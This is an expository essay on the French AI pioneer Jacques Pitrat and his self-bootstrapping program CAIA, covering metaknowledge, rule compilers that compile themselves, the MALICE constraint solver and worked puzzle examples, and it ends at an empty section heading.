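# Jacques Pitrat and CAIA, an artificial scientist meant to help build its own successors

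## Who Pitrat was and why he thought AI must help to build AI

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was a French computer scientist and the first person in France to do research in artificial intelligence (AI). He worked in the field for almost sixty years and spent about the last thirty on one program, CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*, an artificial AI scientist). CAIA solved constraint problems, such as Sudoku, in which the solver must find values for the unknowns that satisfy a set of conditions. It also examined its own work and generated its own code. Pitrat built it because he had come to doubt that people are intelligent enough to create an AI better than themselves on their own. He thought they would need help that only AI could give.

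Pitrat trained at the École Polytechnique and worked from 1959 to 1967 in the central laboratory of the French armaments service, according to Prade and Haton in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)* (2022). His doctoral thesis, begun in 1960 and defended in 1966, was about a program that proved theorems with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing success. In 1967 he moved to the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He retired in 2000 but kept programming until the last months of his life. Cazenave recalls in the obituary *Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)* (2020) that Pitrat liked to say he was the first to translate "artificial intelligence" into French.

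At the CNRS he started a research group that attracted people from the University of Paris 6 and junior lecturers from Caen, Nancy, Strasbourg and elsewhere. Baron and Grandbastien, in *Introduction (FR)* (2022), list seventy theses that he supervised, on subjects as varied as trigonometric equations, electricity exercises written in French, a robot that takes orders in the form of cooking recipes, bridge, and bank credit. Jean-Louis Laurière's 1976 thesis mattered most for Pitrat's own later work. It produced ALICE, a general solver for combinatorial problems and the ancestor of the solver inside CAIA. Baron and Grandbastien, who both belonged to the group, say that Pitrat never put his name on his students' papers.

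### Programs that could do more than one thing

In 1968 Pitrat presented a program that could play several games, founding what researchers now call general game playing. Cazenave reprints the paper in *Jacques Pitrat, l’Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux* (2022). The program took the rules of a game as input, in the form of two algorithms. One listed the legal moves in a position, and the other indicated who, if anyone, had won. Users wrote these algorithms in a small language that Pitrat supplied, which was close to the FORTRAN of the day but had extra statements for moving, capturing, placing or promoting a piece.

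Rules in this form produce a list of moves without the reasons for them. A player under threat needs those reasons, because stopping a move means removing something it depends on. So the program worked through the algorithm and recorded the conditions that led to each move. At every branch, it put the condition it had just met on a stack. It removed that condition at the first instruction the algorithm would reach whichever branch it took, since the condition made no difference from there on. When the algorithm produced a move, the conditions still on the stack were the ones the move required.

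Pitrat's example is an enemy bishop that can capture a piece two squares away on the diagonal. The program lists four conditions for the threat: an enemy piece stands on the first square, that piece is a bishop, the square between is empty, and a friendly piece stands on the last square. If any of these becomes false, the threat is gone, so the defender can consider only moves that capture the bishop, block the diagonal or move the threatened piece away. Pitrat had given the program no information about bishops beyond the rules of chess, and the same procedure also ran on tic-tac-toe.

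Pitrat listed the limits of this generality. The board had to be two-dimensional, the language could not express every game, and some heuristics gave very weak play in some games. Where there was nothing to attack, the program followed a crude principle of keeping as many moves as possible for itself and leaving as few as possible to the opponent.

Pitrat worked on several games, though one was hard enough, because he held that only general systems show even a little intelligence, according to Baron and Grandbastien. The bishop example illustrates this fairly well, since the machine did part of the analysis that the programmer would do in a program for chess alone. He applied the same standard to his students. When Cazenave handed in a parser with the same code pasted three times for three cases, Pitrat remarked that a single algorithm for all three would have been wiser.

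His chess program, which he described in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1977, used plans to limit the number of positions it had to search. Chess offers some thirty legal moves in a typical position, so a search that looks twenty ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player) faces more than 10<sup>29</sup> lines before any pruning. Pitrat's program analysed the starting position carefully, formed plans from it and tried to carry them out. It analysed later positions only when a plan failed, and then made new plans to correct the problem. According to the abstract that Prade and Haton quote, it could find combinations more than twenty ply deep. PARADISE, a similar program that Wilkins describes in *Using Plans in Chess* (1979), searched trees of a few tens of positions and found combinations of up to 19 ply.

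This approach lost out to fast search as a way to win at chess. The number of possible plans can also multiply. By 1980 the computer world champion was Belle, which relied on special hardware for fast search, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly through computing power. Pitrat drew a different lesson from that match than most people did, and in 1998 he published an article urging colleagues to write general game programs instead of ultra-specialised ones like Deep Blue.

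He also had a chess program that could learn from a single example. When it found a new combination, it used the rules of the game to work out why the combination succeeded, then stored the explanation in a general form that it could safely reuse. Cazenave traces the later field of explanation-based learning to this work, and contrasts it with deep learning, which can need hundreds of millions of examples.

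Pitrat's 1985 book on language understanding was part of the same search for generality. He wanted people to be able to give a program knowledge as statements in ordinary language, without having to specify how the program should use it. He gave the lexicon the main role in analysing a sentence.

### The argument from human limits

According to Société informatique de France's *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* (2020), Pitrat turned in the mid-1980s to metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, and from there to the theories of bootstrapping that occupied his last years. In *Artificial Beings* (2009), which presents CAIA at length, he explains that he changed direction because he was struck by how slowly AI was developing and had begun to look for the cause in the researchers themselves.

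Pitrat starts from evolution. Natural selection fitted the human brain to hunting, gathering and raising children. Some of the resulting abilities are useful for mathematics, running a large organisation or AI research, but nothing ever optimised the brain for such work. His favourite example is working memory, which holds about seven items. People hardly notice this limit because everyone shares it and speaks in ways that make listening easier. Pitrat illustrates it with a sentence that puts five nouns before its first verb, on the pattern of "the mouse that the cat that the dog hates devours". Nobody can follow that sentence, but the same facts are easy to follow when arranged as a chain, as in "the dog hates the cat, which devours the mouse".

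He adds that most of what happens in the brain is unconscious, so researchers cannot observe how they do their best work and copy it into a program. Even taking notes disturbs them, because they lose their train of thought if they stop to write down a good idea, but may never find the idea again if they carry on. Pitrat gives this example in "N'oublions pas l'IA forte !" ("Let us not forget strong AI"), a 2018 essay in *Bulletin No 100* of AfIA, the French AI association. By strong AI he meant AI that is general and better than people in every domain. In the same essay, he adds to the list slow neurons and the impossibility of replacing a part of one's brain or adding a new one.

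For these reasons, Pitrat "came to doubt" in 2009 that human intelligence would be enough to build AI, and by 2018 he thought it very probable that it would not be. He called AI both the easiest and the hardest of the sciences, easiest because an intelligence like ours is not very difficult to reach, and hardest because we have only our own limited intelligence to reach it with. If people need an intelligent helper, the only candidate is AI. Jean-Luc Dormoy's slides *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat* (2020) summarize his view that man is too limited to build a general AI alone.

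Pitrat's method was therefore bootstrapping, which means building a system in steps. Version N helps to produce version N+1, which, if it is better, gives more help with version N+2. Each step can then bring a larger improvement or leave people a smaller share of the work. A person, whom Pitrat called the leader of the bootstrap, analyses the results, decides when to make a new version and defines the changes. Pitrat led CAIA's bootstrap, and in *Artificial Beings* he put N at around 1,500, counting from 1985.

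AI can help to build AI without paradox because each version helps to make a later one. Engineers designed the first computers in the 1940s and 1950s without computers, but nobody could design a present-day computer that way. Pitrat gave his students the simpler example of hammers, each generation of which was used to make a better one. He reserved the method for extraordinarily complex problems because it is slow and hard to carry out.

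In the 2018 essay, Pitrat credits the idea to Newell, Shaw and Simon, who described it in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), a report that appeared as a book chapter in 1960. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked up in a table which rules were relevant to that kind of difference. The user had to draw up a new table for every family of problems. The three researchers proposed to have GPS make these tables itself. Finding a good table is also a problem, so GPS could work on it in the usual way, using a table of "meta-differences". People would still have to write that second table, but only once for all families of problems.

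They never got it to run. They simulated it by hand, with many details still undecided. Pitrat thought the task was hard because, unlike someone proving a formula, someone choosing a set of differences may find a good answer and never be sure it is the best. He had met the same difficulty with CAIA when it had to find a method for choosing which intermediate results to keep. He took from the paper its premise that AI can be used to build AI systems.

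### Where the first helper comes from

Even if people are too limited to build a superior AI on their own, it doesn't follow that the AI they can build would help. It might be too weak for that as well.

The premise about evolution is also weaker than it looks, because a brain that is not optimal for AI research may still be adequate for it. Mathematicians have the same seven-item memory as everyone else, and they get around it with notation, paper, libraries and colleagues. Pitrat's comparison with computer design also supports the opposite view, because most of the machines that helped engineers build better machines were not intelligent at all. Perhaps ordinary tools would help AI researchers more than he allowed.

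I think Pitrat's argument still holds because a helper need not be cleverer than the person it helps.

To help build AI, a program only has to be better than its human builder at some part of the work, and programs have the advantages of speed, exact memory and replaceable parts. Pitrat therefore gave CAIA a narrow class of problems in a formal language, let it handle the tasks it was better at, and did the rest himself.

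The first helper is a modest program that somebody writes by hand, so no superior intelligence has to exist at the outset. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA*, compares this approach to writing a compiler, the program that translates a language into machine code, in the same language it translates. Programmers begin with a crude compiler for a small part of the language and use it to build a fuller one. Pitrat likewise began with an engine that handled only a restricted set of rules and ran them in the order he had written them.

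The harder problem is that the leader is still a person, who reads the results and decides what to change with the same seven items of working memory as before. Pitrat concedes in the AfIA essay that success is far from certain, because a bootstrap itself takes a great deal of human intelligence, and he says he learned the hard way that it is not easy to write rules that create rules that create rules. People also cannot serve as a model for abilities they lack. He answers that each step is easier than the whole, because a leader who has a working system can see its weaknesses and gets ideas faster than he would from a blank sheet of paper. That is a good reason to try the method, but it does not guarantee that the steps will keep getting easier.

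Cazenave sees the same idea in AlphaZero, the 2018 program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against earlier versions of itself. The comparison holds only in part, because people designed AlphaZero's learning algorithm and it stayed the same throughout training, whereas Pitrat wanted the system to take over the design of its methods too.

### His quarrel with the field

Pitrat had doubts about his colleagues' approach to AI before CAIA existed. In 1979 he replied to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose book on the limits of AI had annoyed much of the field. Pitrat treated the book as if it had two authors. The first thought that computers have limits that minds escape, and Pitrat answered that nobody could prove the human mind did not have the same limits. The second thought that the approaches of the time were bound to fail, and Porcheron reports that Pitrat agreed entirely.

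Pitrat objected to the plan of interviewing human experts and writing their knowledge into programs, which was about to become the main work in AI under the name of expert systems. He argued that experts cannot list what they know, because much of it is unconscious and the rest comes to mind only when they face a problem that needs it. Programs would therefore have to discover knowledge for themselves, which would require knowledge about how to find knowledge. They would also need knowledge about how to use what they found, since a program with everything built in would be too big for anyone to correct. Expert systems succeeded in industry, finance and medicine in the 1980s, before difficulties of the kind he had described limited their spread.

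He could be blunt with colleagues. In 1995 he published a two-page piece in *ACM Computing Surveys* titled *AI Systems Are Dumb Because AI Researchers Are Too Clever*. When Go programs began to choose their moves by playing out large numbers of random games, a technique known as Monte Carlo search, he called it "random Go" and continued to prefer rules, constraints and systems that could examine themselves. But from 2007 on, variants of Monte Carlo search won every competition in general game playing, the discipline he had founded.

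Some of Pitrat's complaints were about how research is organised. He thought reviewers judge papers conjunctively, requiring them to satisfy every criterion, which discourages originality and risk. He would have preferred a disjunctive judgement, in which one real merit could be enough to accept a paper. On his blog in May 2017, he wrote that a system like CAIA needs a researcher who gives it at least half of his time for many years, which, as Baron and Grandbastien observe, hardly fits a present-day career in public research. He also did not expect the successes of weak, or specialised, AI to lead anyone to adopt his approach, which would produce results only in the very long term. In October 2015, after 55 years in AI and 30 on CAIA, he said that he did not have another 55 to finish the job and hoped others would take it on.

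## Knowledge about knowledge, and how a system comes to write itself

To help build AI, a program must be able to read and change the knowledge in another program or in itself. This is hard with ordinary code, which mixes facts about a subject with instructions about what to do next, so Pitrat worked with rules.

A rule-based program keeps a list of facts, such as "Russell is a logician", and a list of if-then rules, such as "if x is a logician, then x is strange". A separate program, the inference engine, finds rules whose premises (the "if" part) match the facts and adds their conclusions (the "then" part) to the list of facts. Here it would add "Russell is strange". Expert systems used the same design. The Russell example comes from Porcheron, who wrote his thesis under Pitrat.

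### Knowledge without instructions for use

Pitrat wanted the rules to be declarative, meaning that they state something without specifying when or how to use it. His example in the AfIA essay is the French grammar rule that an article agrees in gender and number with its noun. A program could use that rule to choose an article, find a mistake in someone's text or work out the gender of an unfamiliar noun. Procedural knowledge, the kind in an ordinary program, includes instructions for its use, so each of those tasks would need its own code.

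Pitrat gives a more technical example in *Colloque Métaconnaissance de Berder, 19-21 septembre 2001* (2001), the proceedings of a workshop that his laboratory, LIP6, organised. It comes from MALICE, the constraint solver that he later used in CAIA. Under one of its rules, an equation is contradictory if the largest possible value of one side is below the smallest possible value of the other. For example, if x + y = 20 but neither unknown can exceed 9, the left side is at most 18, so the solver can abandon that case. The rule allows MALICE to draw this conclusion but does not require it to look for such contradictions.

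Checking may be worthwhile when a new equation appears, when the maximum of an unknown on one side falls, or when the minimum of an unknown on the other side rises. Each occasion provides different starting information, so the system compiles the rule into a different C program for each. A separate list sets the priority of the check. For a new equation, the priority is high if there are two unknowns and very low if there are fifteen, since a long equation takes longer to check and seldom yields a contradiction. Pitrat could adjust these priorities without changing the rule. If he chose them badly, MALICE would waste time, but the rule would still be correct.

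This separation makes declarative knowledge easy to add, remove or correct. But Pitrat thought truly declarative knowledge was rare, because people who want a program to run fast add instructions for how to use the knowledge, often in a hidden form. One example is ordering a list of rules so that the engine reads the most useful ones first.

### Rules about rules

If the rules do not contain instructions for use, something else has to supply them. An engine that tries every rule on every fact may be fast enough with fifteen rules, but becomes very slow with thousands. A programmer can write better choices into the engine, but then the knowledge of how to use the rules is procedural again, and hard to change.

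Baron and Grandbastien trace Pitrat's work on metaknowledge to this problem. In a 1982 talk, he proposed putting the knowledge of how to use rules in declarative form too. The idea went back to his theorem prover of the 1960s, which could discover "metatheorems" that condensed a series of steps into one.

A meta-rule is a rule about other rules. Porcheron gives two simple examples. If rule R1 has fewer premises than rule R2, R1 is easier to evaluate. If R1 has fewer conclusions than R2, R1 is less interesting to evaluate. The programmer adds facts about the rules, such as how many premises each one has, to the list of facts, and the ordinary inference engine then applies the meta-rules.

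These meta-rules can conflict. A rule with one premise and one conclusion is easier than one with five premises and four conclusions, but also less interesting, so another meta-rule has to determine which to try first. Something must also determine when to use the meta-rules, which looks like the start of an infinite regress.

Pitrat's solution was to write meta-rules in the same language as rules, so that they could apply to themselves. In the AfIA essay he describes replacing a module with one that creates it, then replacing that one in the same way, and so on. He says this process always ends at modules that create modules of their own kind. It can take only a few steps. For example, finding the symmetries of a constraint problem is a meta-problem, but one can also state it as a constraint problem, so the same solver can handle it.

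### Knowledge that finds knowledge

Pitrat also wanted metaknowledge for discovering new knowledge, which Porcheron considers far harder than using existing knowledge well. In his lectures, Pitrat used the example of AM and EURISKO, two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describes AM as an experiment in learning by discovery, in which a large body of heuristics guided the program towards fruitful topics and experiments. EURISKO was meant to learn new heuristics as well.

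Pitrat picked out the heuristic of examining extreme cases. When a concept involves a set, this means studying the cases in which the set has very few or very many members. One example is the set of divisors of a whole number. Every number above 1 has at least two divisors, 1 and itself, and the numbers with no others are the primes. The heuristic leads to the primes even though it contains nothing specific to primes, or even to arithmetic.

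Porcheron says that numbers with unusually many divisors yield nothing interesting at first sight, although the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan published a long paper on them in 1915. A discovery program therefore also needs a way to tell which of its new concepts are worth keeping, and that is harder to put into a rule.

Pitrat looked for metaknowledge of this kind in his colleagues' papers. In the LIP6 proceedings he reviewed the development of Rolling Stone, a program by Junghanns and Schaeffer for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes stones through a maze to target squares. The first version solved none of the 90 test problems and the last solved 57. For each change, Pitrat wrote down a general principle that a machine might have followed in the researchers' place. For instance, the program went from solving 5 problems to solving 17 when they let it treat a run of pushes, such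 as those that take a stone through a tunnel, as a single move. Pitrat's principle is to combine actions that usually make sense together.

Another change lowered the score from 5 to 4. Junghanns and Schaeffer kept it anyway because they thought the idea was sound and the result was bad luck, and they later confirmed that it helped the finished program. Pitrat turned this into a meta-principle: do not abandon a sound principle because of a slight loss, but check later that it brings an improvement. This is good advice for a researcher, but a program would need more knowledge to follow it, because it would have to judge for itself which principles are sound.

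### Bootstrapping a compiler, then a rule language

If rules process all rules, including themselves, there is nothing to process them with at the start. A compiler written in its own language has the same problem, since it would have to exist already to translate itself.

In Porcheron's account, the crude first compiler is written in machine code and handles only a small part of the language, such as a version with only one of its two kinds of loop. Programmers use that small part to write a compiler for a larger part, then run it through the crude compiler to get a working program that translates the larger part. They repeat this, each time writing in the part they can already translate, until they have a compiler for the whole language, written in that language. Pitrat remarked that the method is useful whenever we think that a job would be easier if we had already done it.

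He found that it also works for a rule language. The builder writes a starting engine for part of the language by hand, and must give it the rules in a good order. Some of these are meta-rules, which analyse other rules and translate them into efficient programs. The builder uses these to produce a better engine, which accepts the full language and chooses the order itself. The builder can then restate the meta-rules in the full language, in any order, and let the better engine process them. The system then compiles the rules that made it and no longer needs the starting engine.

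According to Pitrat, a bootstrap "hates perfection". There is no point in polishing a module that will run only once, to produce its own replacement.

### MACISTE

Pitrat put these ideas into practice from 1983 in a system called MACISTE. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, recalls a talk Pitrat gave about it in Montpellier in 1986. Its inference engine started as an ordinary program. Pitrat gradually replaced the engine's instructions with rules for using rules, so the program shrank as the metaknowledge grew. He suggested measuring progress by a half-life, the time it takes to halve the number of instructions. When a software researcher asked how he dealt with termination and proofs of programs, Pitrat answered that the asylums are full of people with bugs.

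The half-life suits a project in which a new version may need less hand-written code without performing any better than the old one. But it doesn't measure how hard the remaining instructions are to replace, and if the amount of hand-written code only keeps halving, it never reaches zero.

Pitrat's *Implementation of a reflective system* (1996) describes how MACISTE used metaknowledge to compile all its own knowledge, including the metaknowledge. Basile Starynkevitch, to whom Pitrat gave a copy of the 2001 version, reports in the LIP6 proceedings that a single command made it regenerate all its code, producing 1,154 files with 138,904 lines of C in about 4 minutes and 20 seconds of processor time. One of its more than 750 packets of rules contained Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. MACISTE turned this packet into two C functions, one of which used a simple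 loop in place of a procedure that called itself.

MACISTE still relied on the Linux kernel, about twenty library functions and a standard C compiler. Pitrat often said that the operating system and the compiler were black boxes he ought to get rid of.

Starynkevitch spent about twenty hours on the system and understood only a very small part of it. He printed one short packet of rules, ALCTV, with the C code that MACISTE had made from it. He did not know what the packet did and left readers to guess. This difficulty is awkward for an approach meant to make knowledge easy to read and change. The cryptic names and lack of comments were part of the cause, and Starynkevitch proposed adding a description to every packet. But Pitrat also concedes in the same volume that MACISTE's language was only partly declarative. He wanted to restate its metaknowledge in the form of MALICE's rules, so that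 the system could modify it and people could understand it more easily.

### A system that compiled part of itself

Porcheron tested the method on a smaller scale for his 1990 thesis. His system, MILORE, had 500 meta-rules for compiling a rule language, of which 100 generated the starting language and 400 analysed and compiled the final one.

The analysis begins by working out which rules influence which others. Porcheron gives the example of a rule that makes a friend of your friend your friend too, provided this person is over 20. The rule both depends on friendships and adds them, so each new friendship may allow it to apply again. A meta-rule detects such influences by finding a relation that appears in both the conclusions of one rule and the premises of another, or of the same rule. Here it reveals a risk of an endless loop. The system builds a graph of all these influences, divides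 it into connected groups of rules and orders the groups. It then decides how to run them efficiently, for example how much information to keep in memory.

Porcheron first applied MILORE to about fifteen rules for diagnosing faults in a computer system. The rules came from a prototype expert system at the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, where he was doing his thesis. Once compiled, they ran much faster than on a conventional inference engine. Pitrat told him this was very good, but that he now had to apply the meta-rules to themselves.

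He did this with about 40 of them, the ones that compiled the premises of rules. He measured how long they took on a conventional engine, on the starting engine and on the final engine. The starting engine had an advantage because he had chosen the order of its rules and of the premises within each rule. The final engine received the rules in no particular order and worked from the system's own compilation of them. It was clearly faster than the conventional engine and slightly faster than the starting engine.

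The comparison with the starting engine matters most, even though the gain was small. The system lost no speed without Porcheron's ordering, so it had taken over work that he had previously done by hand. Porcheron calls this self-improvement, which is fair if it means that the meta-rules became faster and more declarative. They still did the same job, and the system was no better at discovering anything. Repeating the exercise would probably not have changed this. A compiler that has already compiled itself normally produces the same program again from the same source, so somebody would have to write better rules to improve it.

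### What the system would need to go on by itself

Pitrat wanted the system to take over that work as well. CAIA did some of it, since one of CAIA's components generated knowledge for MALICE, according to *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (Pitrat, 2008). But Pitrat admitted that rules that create rules that create rules are hard to write. Their author has to foresee how rules that do not yet exist will behave, and a mistake may appear only two levels down.

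Pitrat also left open how little a system needs to begin with. Porcheron says Pitrat always stressed how extremely difficult it was to find the "minimal" set of metaknowledge about learning from which AI could go on to build itself. The problem is different for compilers because the programmer knows what the finished language must contain and can start with any part of it that is rich enough to write a compiler in, whereas Pitrat had no such description of a finished discoverer.

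Porcheron and Cazenave both see AlphaZero as a continuation of Pitrat's idea. Its neural network has a policy, which proposes moves, and a value, which estimates who will win. A search uses both to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Each version of the network thus plays the games from which the next one learns, a process Cazenave calls "bootstrapping the policy and the value".

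AlphaZero bootstraps its play but not its training method, so the counterpart of Porcheron's experiment would be a training program that worked on its own code. In another respect AlphaZero went much further than MILORE, because it learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a level nobody could have taught it, whereas MILORE only reorganised rules that Porcheron had written. Pitrat wanted a system that could both work on its own code and discover things nobody had taught it. It would also keep what it learned in a form it could examine and change, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

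## What CAIA did, and how far it can be judged

CAIA was Pitrat's attempt at such a system. He built it around the solver MALICE, which he modelled on Laurière's ALICE.

### The solver

ALICE (A Language for Intelligent Combinatorial Exploration) had two parts, a language for stating problems and a general solver for anything stated in it. In a set of slides, *Le système CHERCHEUR*, Pitrat explains why he started from ALICE. The slides are undated but probably predate his 2008 report, since he had not yet named the system CAIA. One reason for choosing ALICE was that it was fast as well as general. Pitrat thought a general solver could even outperform a program written for a single problem, because it has more methods to draw on and can choose the order in which to try the unknowns as it runs, using information a programmer would not have in advance.

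ALICE's rules remove possible values, find contradictions and create new constraints. Suppose that five different whole numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 16. Any four of them add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so none of the five can be greater than 6, and the solver can eliminate 7, 8 and 9 without trying them. When no rule gives a new result, the solver has to guess a value and work out what follows, and each guess adds branches to a search tree.

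MALICE puts off guessing for as long as it can by trying every rule that might apply. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit, it had to guess only once, between two values for E. One column of the sum reads O + E = O, so E is 0 if nothing is carried into that column and 9 if a 1 is carried in. MALICE tried both, found the solution and showed that there was no other. It also tried many rules that led nowhere, but it could leave those out when it explained the result.

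Pitrat called this the intelligent method. Quinqueton describes two other modes. In the combinatorial mode, MALICE writes a brute-force program for the problem, compiles it and runs it. In the improved combinatorial mode, it first reasons to narrow the possible values and add useful constraints, and writes the program only when it would otherwise have to guess.

Laurière had already combined the two approaches in RABBIT, his successor to ALICE. RABBIT kept reasoning while each guess removed enough values from the other unknowns, then generated a program for that point in the search. It had the program start with the unknown that appeared most in heavily weighted constraints. Equalities had the highest weight and "different from" the lowest, because equalities are harder to satisfy, and RABBIT divided each weight by the number of unknowns in the constraint.

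A brute-force program can check an enormous number of cases, but a person can learn little from a list of failed cases. The intelligent method produces an argument that a person can read and CAIA can also examine.

### Five agents and a magic cube

MALICE is the lowest of CAIA's five agents. MONITOR controls it, MANAGER plans the work, ADVISOR checks MANAGER's choices, and ZEUS watches over the other four. *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA* (Lucas, 2022) follows one problem through the system. The task is to put the numbers from 1 to 27 into the cells of a 3 × 3 × 3 cube so that each of the 15 planes of nine cells, including the diagonal ones, has the same sum.

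Before MALICE starts on the cube, MANAGER looks for symmetries. Turning a solved cube on its side gives another solution, so a solver that ignores symmetry will repeat the same work many times. Finding symmetries is a meta-problem, a problem that arises in solving another one, and MANAGER gives it to MALICE as a set of constraints. MALICE must find a rearrangement of the 27 cells that leaves the original constraints unchanged. The unknowns are the cells' new positions, and every plane must become a plane.

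MALICE found all 47 symmetries that the geometry allows. A cube has 48 rotations and reflections, but one of them leaves every cell where it is.

The search is harder because constraints can change places too. Lucas gives the example of V1 + V2 = V3 and V4 + V5 = V6. Swapping the first three unknowns with the last three turns each constraint into the other, so the pair as a whole stays the same. MALICE therefore has to find both a rearrangement of the unknowns and a matching rearrangement of the constraints.

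MANAGER then adds constraints to exclude the duplicates. One of the symmetries moves cell 1 to cell 9, and since all the numbers differ, MANAGER can break it by requiring the number in cell 1 to be smaller than the number in cell 9. A single constraint may break several symmetries, and 14 constraints were enough to break all 47.

MALICE then works on the cube itself. MONITOR checks whether MALICE is getting closer to a solution, picks the next unknown to guess, and decides whether further deductions are worth making. The symmetries help here too, as Lucas (2020) shows in slides with the same title. MALICE finds that the number at the centre of the cube and those at the centres of two opposite faces add up to 42.

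This is easy to check. The numbers from 1 to 27 add up to 378, and three parallel planes with equal sums contain them all, so each plane adds up to 126. Four planes contain the line through those three cells. Together they add up to 504, and they include every cell once, except the three on the line, which they include four times. The three extra copies of the line therefore add up to 504 − 378 = 126, so the line adds up to 42. By symmetry, MALICE gets the same result for the other two lines through the centre without deriving it again.

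ADVISOR and ZEUS matter more over a long run than on a single problem. ADVISOR tests whether MANAGER is carrying out interesting tasks. An interrupt starts ZEUS, which checks that the other agents are working and restarts MANAGER if necessary.

MANAGER missed one symmetry of the cube. If you replace every number V with 28 − V, each plane still adds to 126, because 9 × 28 − 126 = 126. MANAGER considered only rearrangements of the cells, but this symmetry changes the numbers. It also worked from the original statement of the problem, in which the common sum was still unknown. Lucas adds that it missed "local" symmetries in some other problems.

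Lucas, a former student of Laurière's, read a draft of Pitrat's article on symmetry around 2000 and found the method new, simple and elegant. He still considers it ahead of other work in many respects, and notes that most research on symmetry in such problems came later. This is a specialist's opinion of a specific part of CAIA, though he gave it in a volume of tributes. He also notes that Pitrat's later article on symmetry does not give the exact formulation of the problem, so readers have to guess how it was expressed in MALICE's language.

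### The Saint-Exupéry problem

ALICE accepted only problems whose unknowns had a finite number of possible values. In the AfIA essay, Pitrat describes allowing infinitely many as the next step towards generality, and in 2019 he published on his blog a solution by CAIA to a problem of this kind. It comes from a puzzle attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, about a box built from one-centimetre dice. The height of the box equals the diagonal of its base, and the area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime number. If A and B are the sides of the base, C is the height and P is the prime, then

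A × B = 311,850 × P

A² + B² = C²

CAIA first found that A and B were interchangeable, so it added the constraint B ≤ A. Since the product A × B is even, CAIA then split the problem into three cases: both numbers are even, only A is even, or only B is even.

If both are even, their product is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is even but not a multiple of 4, P must be even too. The only even prime is 2, so the product is 623,700. CAIA tried the 30 ways to write this as a product of two even numbers, such as 3,850 × 162, and A² + B² was never a perfect square.

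If only one of them is even, C is odd. The square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the square of the even side, being the difference between two odd squares, is a multiple of 8. That is possible only if the side itself is a multiple of 4, which again makes P equal to 2. With A even there were 36 pairs to try, and none worked. With A odd there were 24, and two of them gave solutions:

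| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 825 | 756 | 1,119 |
| 1,155 | 540 | 1,275 |

CAIA numbered the constraints as it derived them. The first one it needed for the explanation, the split into cases, was number 22, and P = 2 in the first case was number 34. Much of what it deduced in between was useless, and it removed this from the final explanation.

The human proof, which Pitrat found on a French puzzle site, uses no trial and error until the very end. It introduces a fraction M/N, equal to (C − A)/B in lowest terms, and shows that for some whole number D the sides are A = D(N² − M²) and B = 2DMN. The first equation becomes

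2 × M × N × (N − M) × (N + M) × D² = 311,850 × P

One of M and N is even, so the left side is a multiple of 4 and P must be 2. D² then has to divide 311,850, so D divides 45, which leaves only a few cases. The two solutions have D = 3 and D = 15.

Pitrat preferred CAIA's solution because it was clearer, though the human one was shorter. Quinqueton agrees that the human proof is not very good for teaching, since it depends on quantities invented purely for the proof. CAIA's cases are also easier to check than the human proof, which has a small gap in Quinqueton's version. He infers that one of M and N is even because they have no common factor, but 1 and 3 have no common factor and are both odd. The step is valid only if we let B be the side divisible by the higher power of 2.

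The invented quantities are the most interesting part of the human proof because the same substitution describes every right-angled triangle with whole-number sides, which makes it useful far beyond this puzzle. By contrast, CAIA's solution consists of two facts about remainders and 90 trials. In his slides, Pitrat listed creating new rules among the system's tasks. He observed that human solvers don't know every useful rule but can find new ones when they need them, and that a program attempting this has to prove theorems without knowing what it is looking for. The Saint-Exupéry solution is evidence that CAIA could reason well with the ideas it had, but not that it could find new ones.

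### A month without supervision

Pitrat usually started CAIA and left it alone for a long run, which he called a life, rather than running it on one problem at a time. He did not look at what it was doing during these runs. By the time of *Artificial Beings*, he had run it for several lives of more than three million seconds each, or about five weeks, on an ordinary PC with a 1.8 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory.

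During a life, CAIA created and used methods for solving problems, invented new problems, and ran experiments to see whether another method would have found a better solution. The abstract of Pitrat's 2008 report adds that MANAGER searched for anomalies in the results and explained why MALICE had not found an elegant solution. Inventing problems, like finding symmetries, partly involved constraints, so MALICE could help with it.

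Bugs occurred in every life, but none stopped the system. CAIA could break out of an endless loop and identify the faulty instructions, and it could analyse its experiments, but Pitrat had to correct the instructions and interpret the analyses. He ended each life after about a month because by then he had more than enough improvements to make.

Running experiments for five weeks was impressively autonomous for a program of that period, but CAIA left someone else to work out what the results meant. In that respect it was closer to a very good laboratory assistant than to a scientist.

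CAIA did learn some things that affected its own performance. In ALICE and MALICE, part of the knowledge concerns when to use which rule. Pitrat put this part into declarative form so that the system could change it, and gave the name "method" to a complete set of such knowledge. He wrote one method himself. The system learned another by working out the reasons for MALICE's weaknesses, such as why it had not found a solution sooner. His slides compare the two on 512 problems, which have 4,862 solutions in total:

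| | Pitrat's method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions reached | 149,045 | 117,833 |
| Nodes in the search trees | 829,295 | 712,706 |
| Time in seconds | 11,352 | 16,436 |

The learned method ran into 21% fewer contradictions and needed 14% fewer nodes than Pitrat's, but it took 45% longer because it spent about 23 milliseconds on each node instead of 14. It used more reasoning to avoid guesses. That counts as progress if the goal is an elegant solution with a small tree, which is what Pitrat wanted from MALICE, but the old method was better for anyone who only needed the answers.

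These are the most useful figures he gave, because they cover both the machine's work and his own on the same task. They would be more useful if he had said whether the system had learned its method from the same 512 problems. Totals can also mislead, since a few very hard problems may account for most of the nodes.

### How much of CAIA was CAIA's own work

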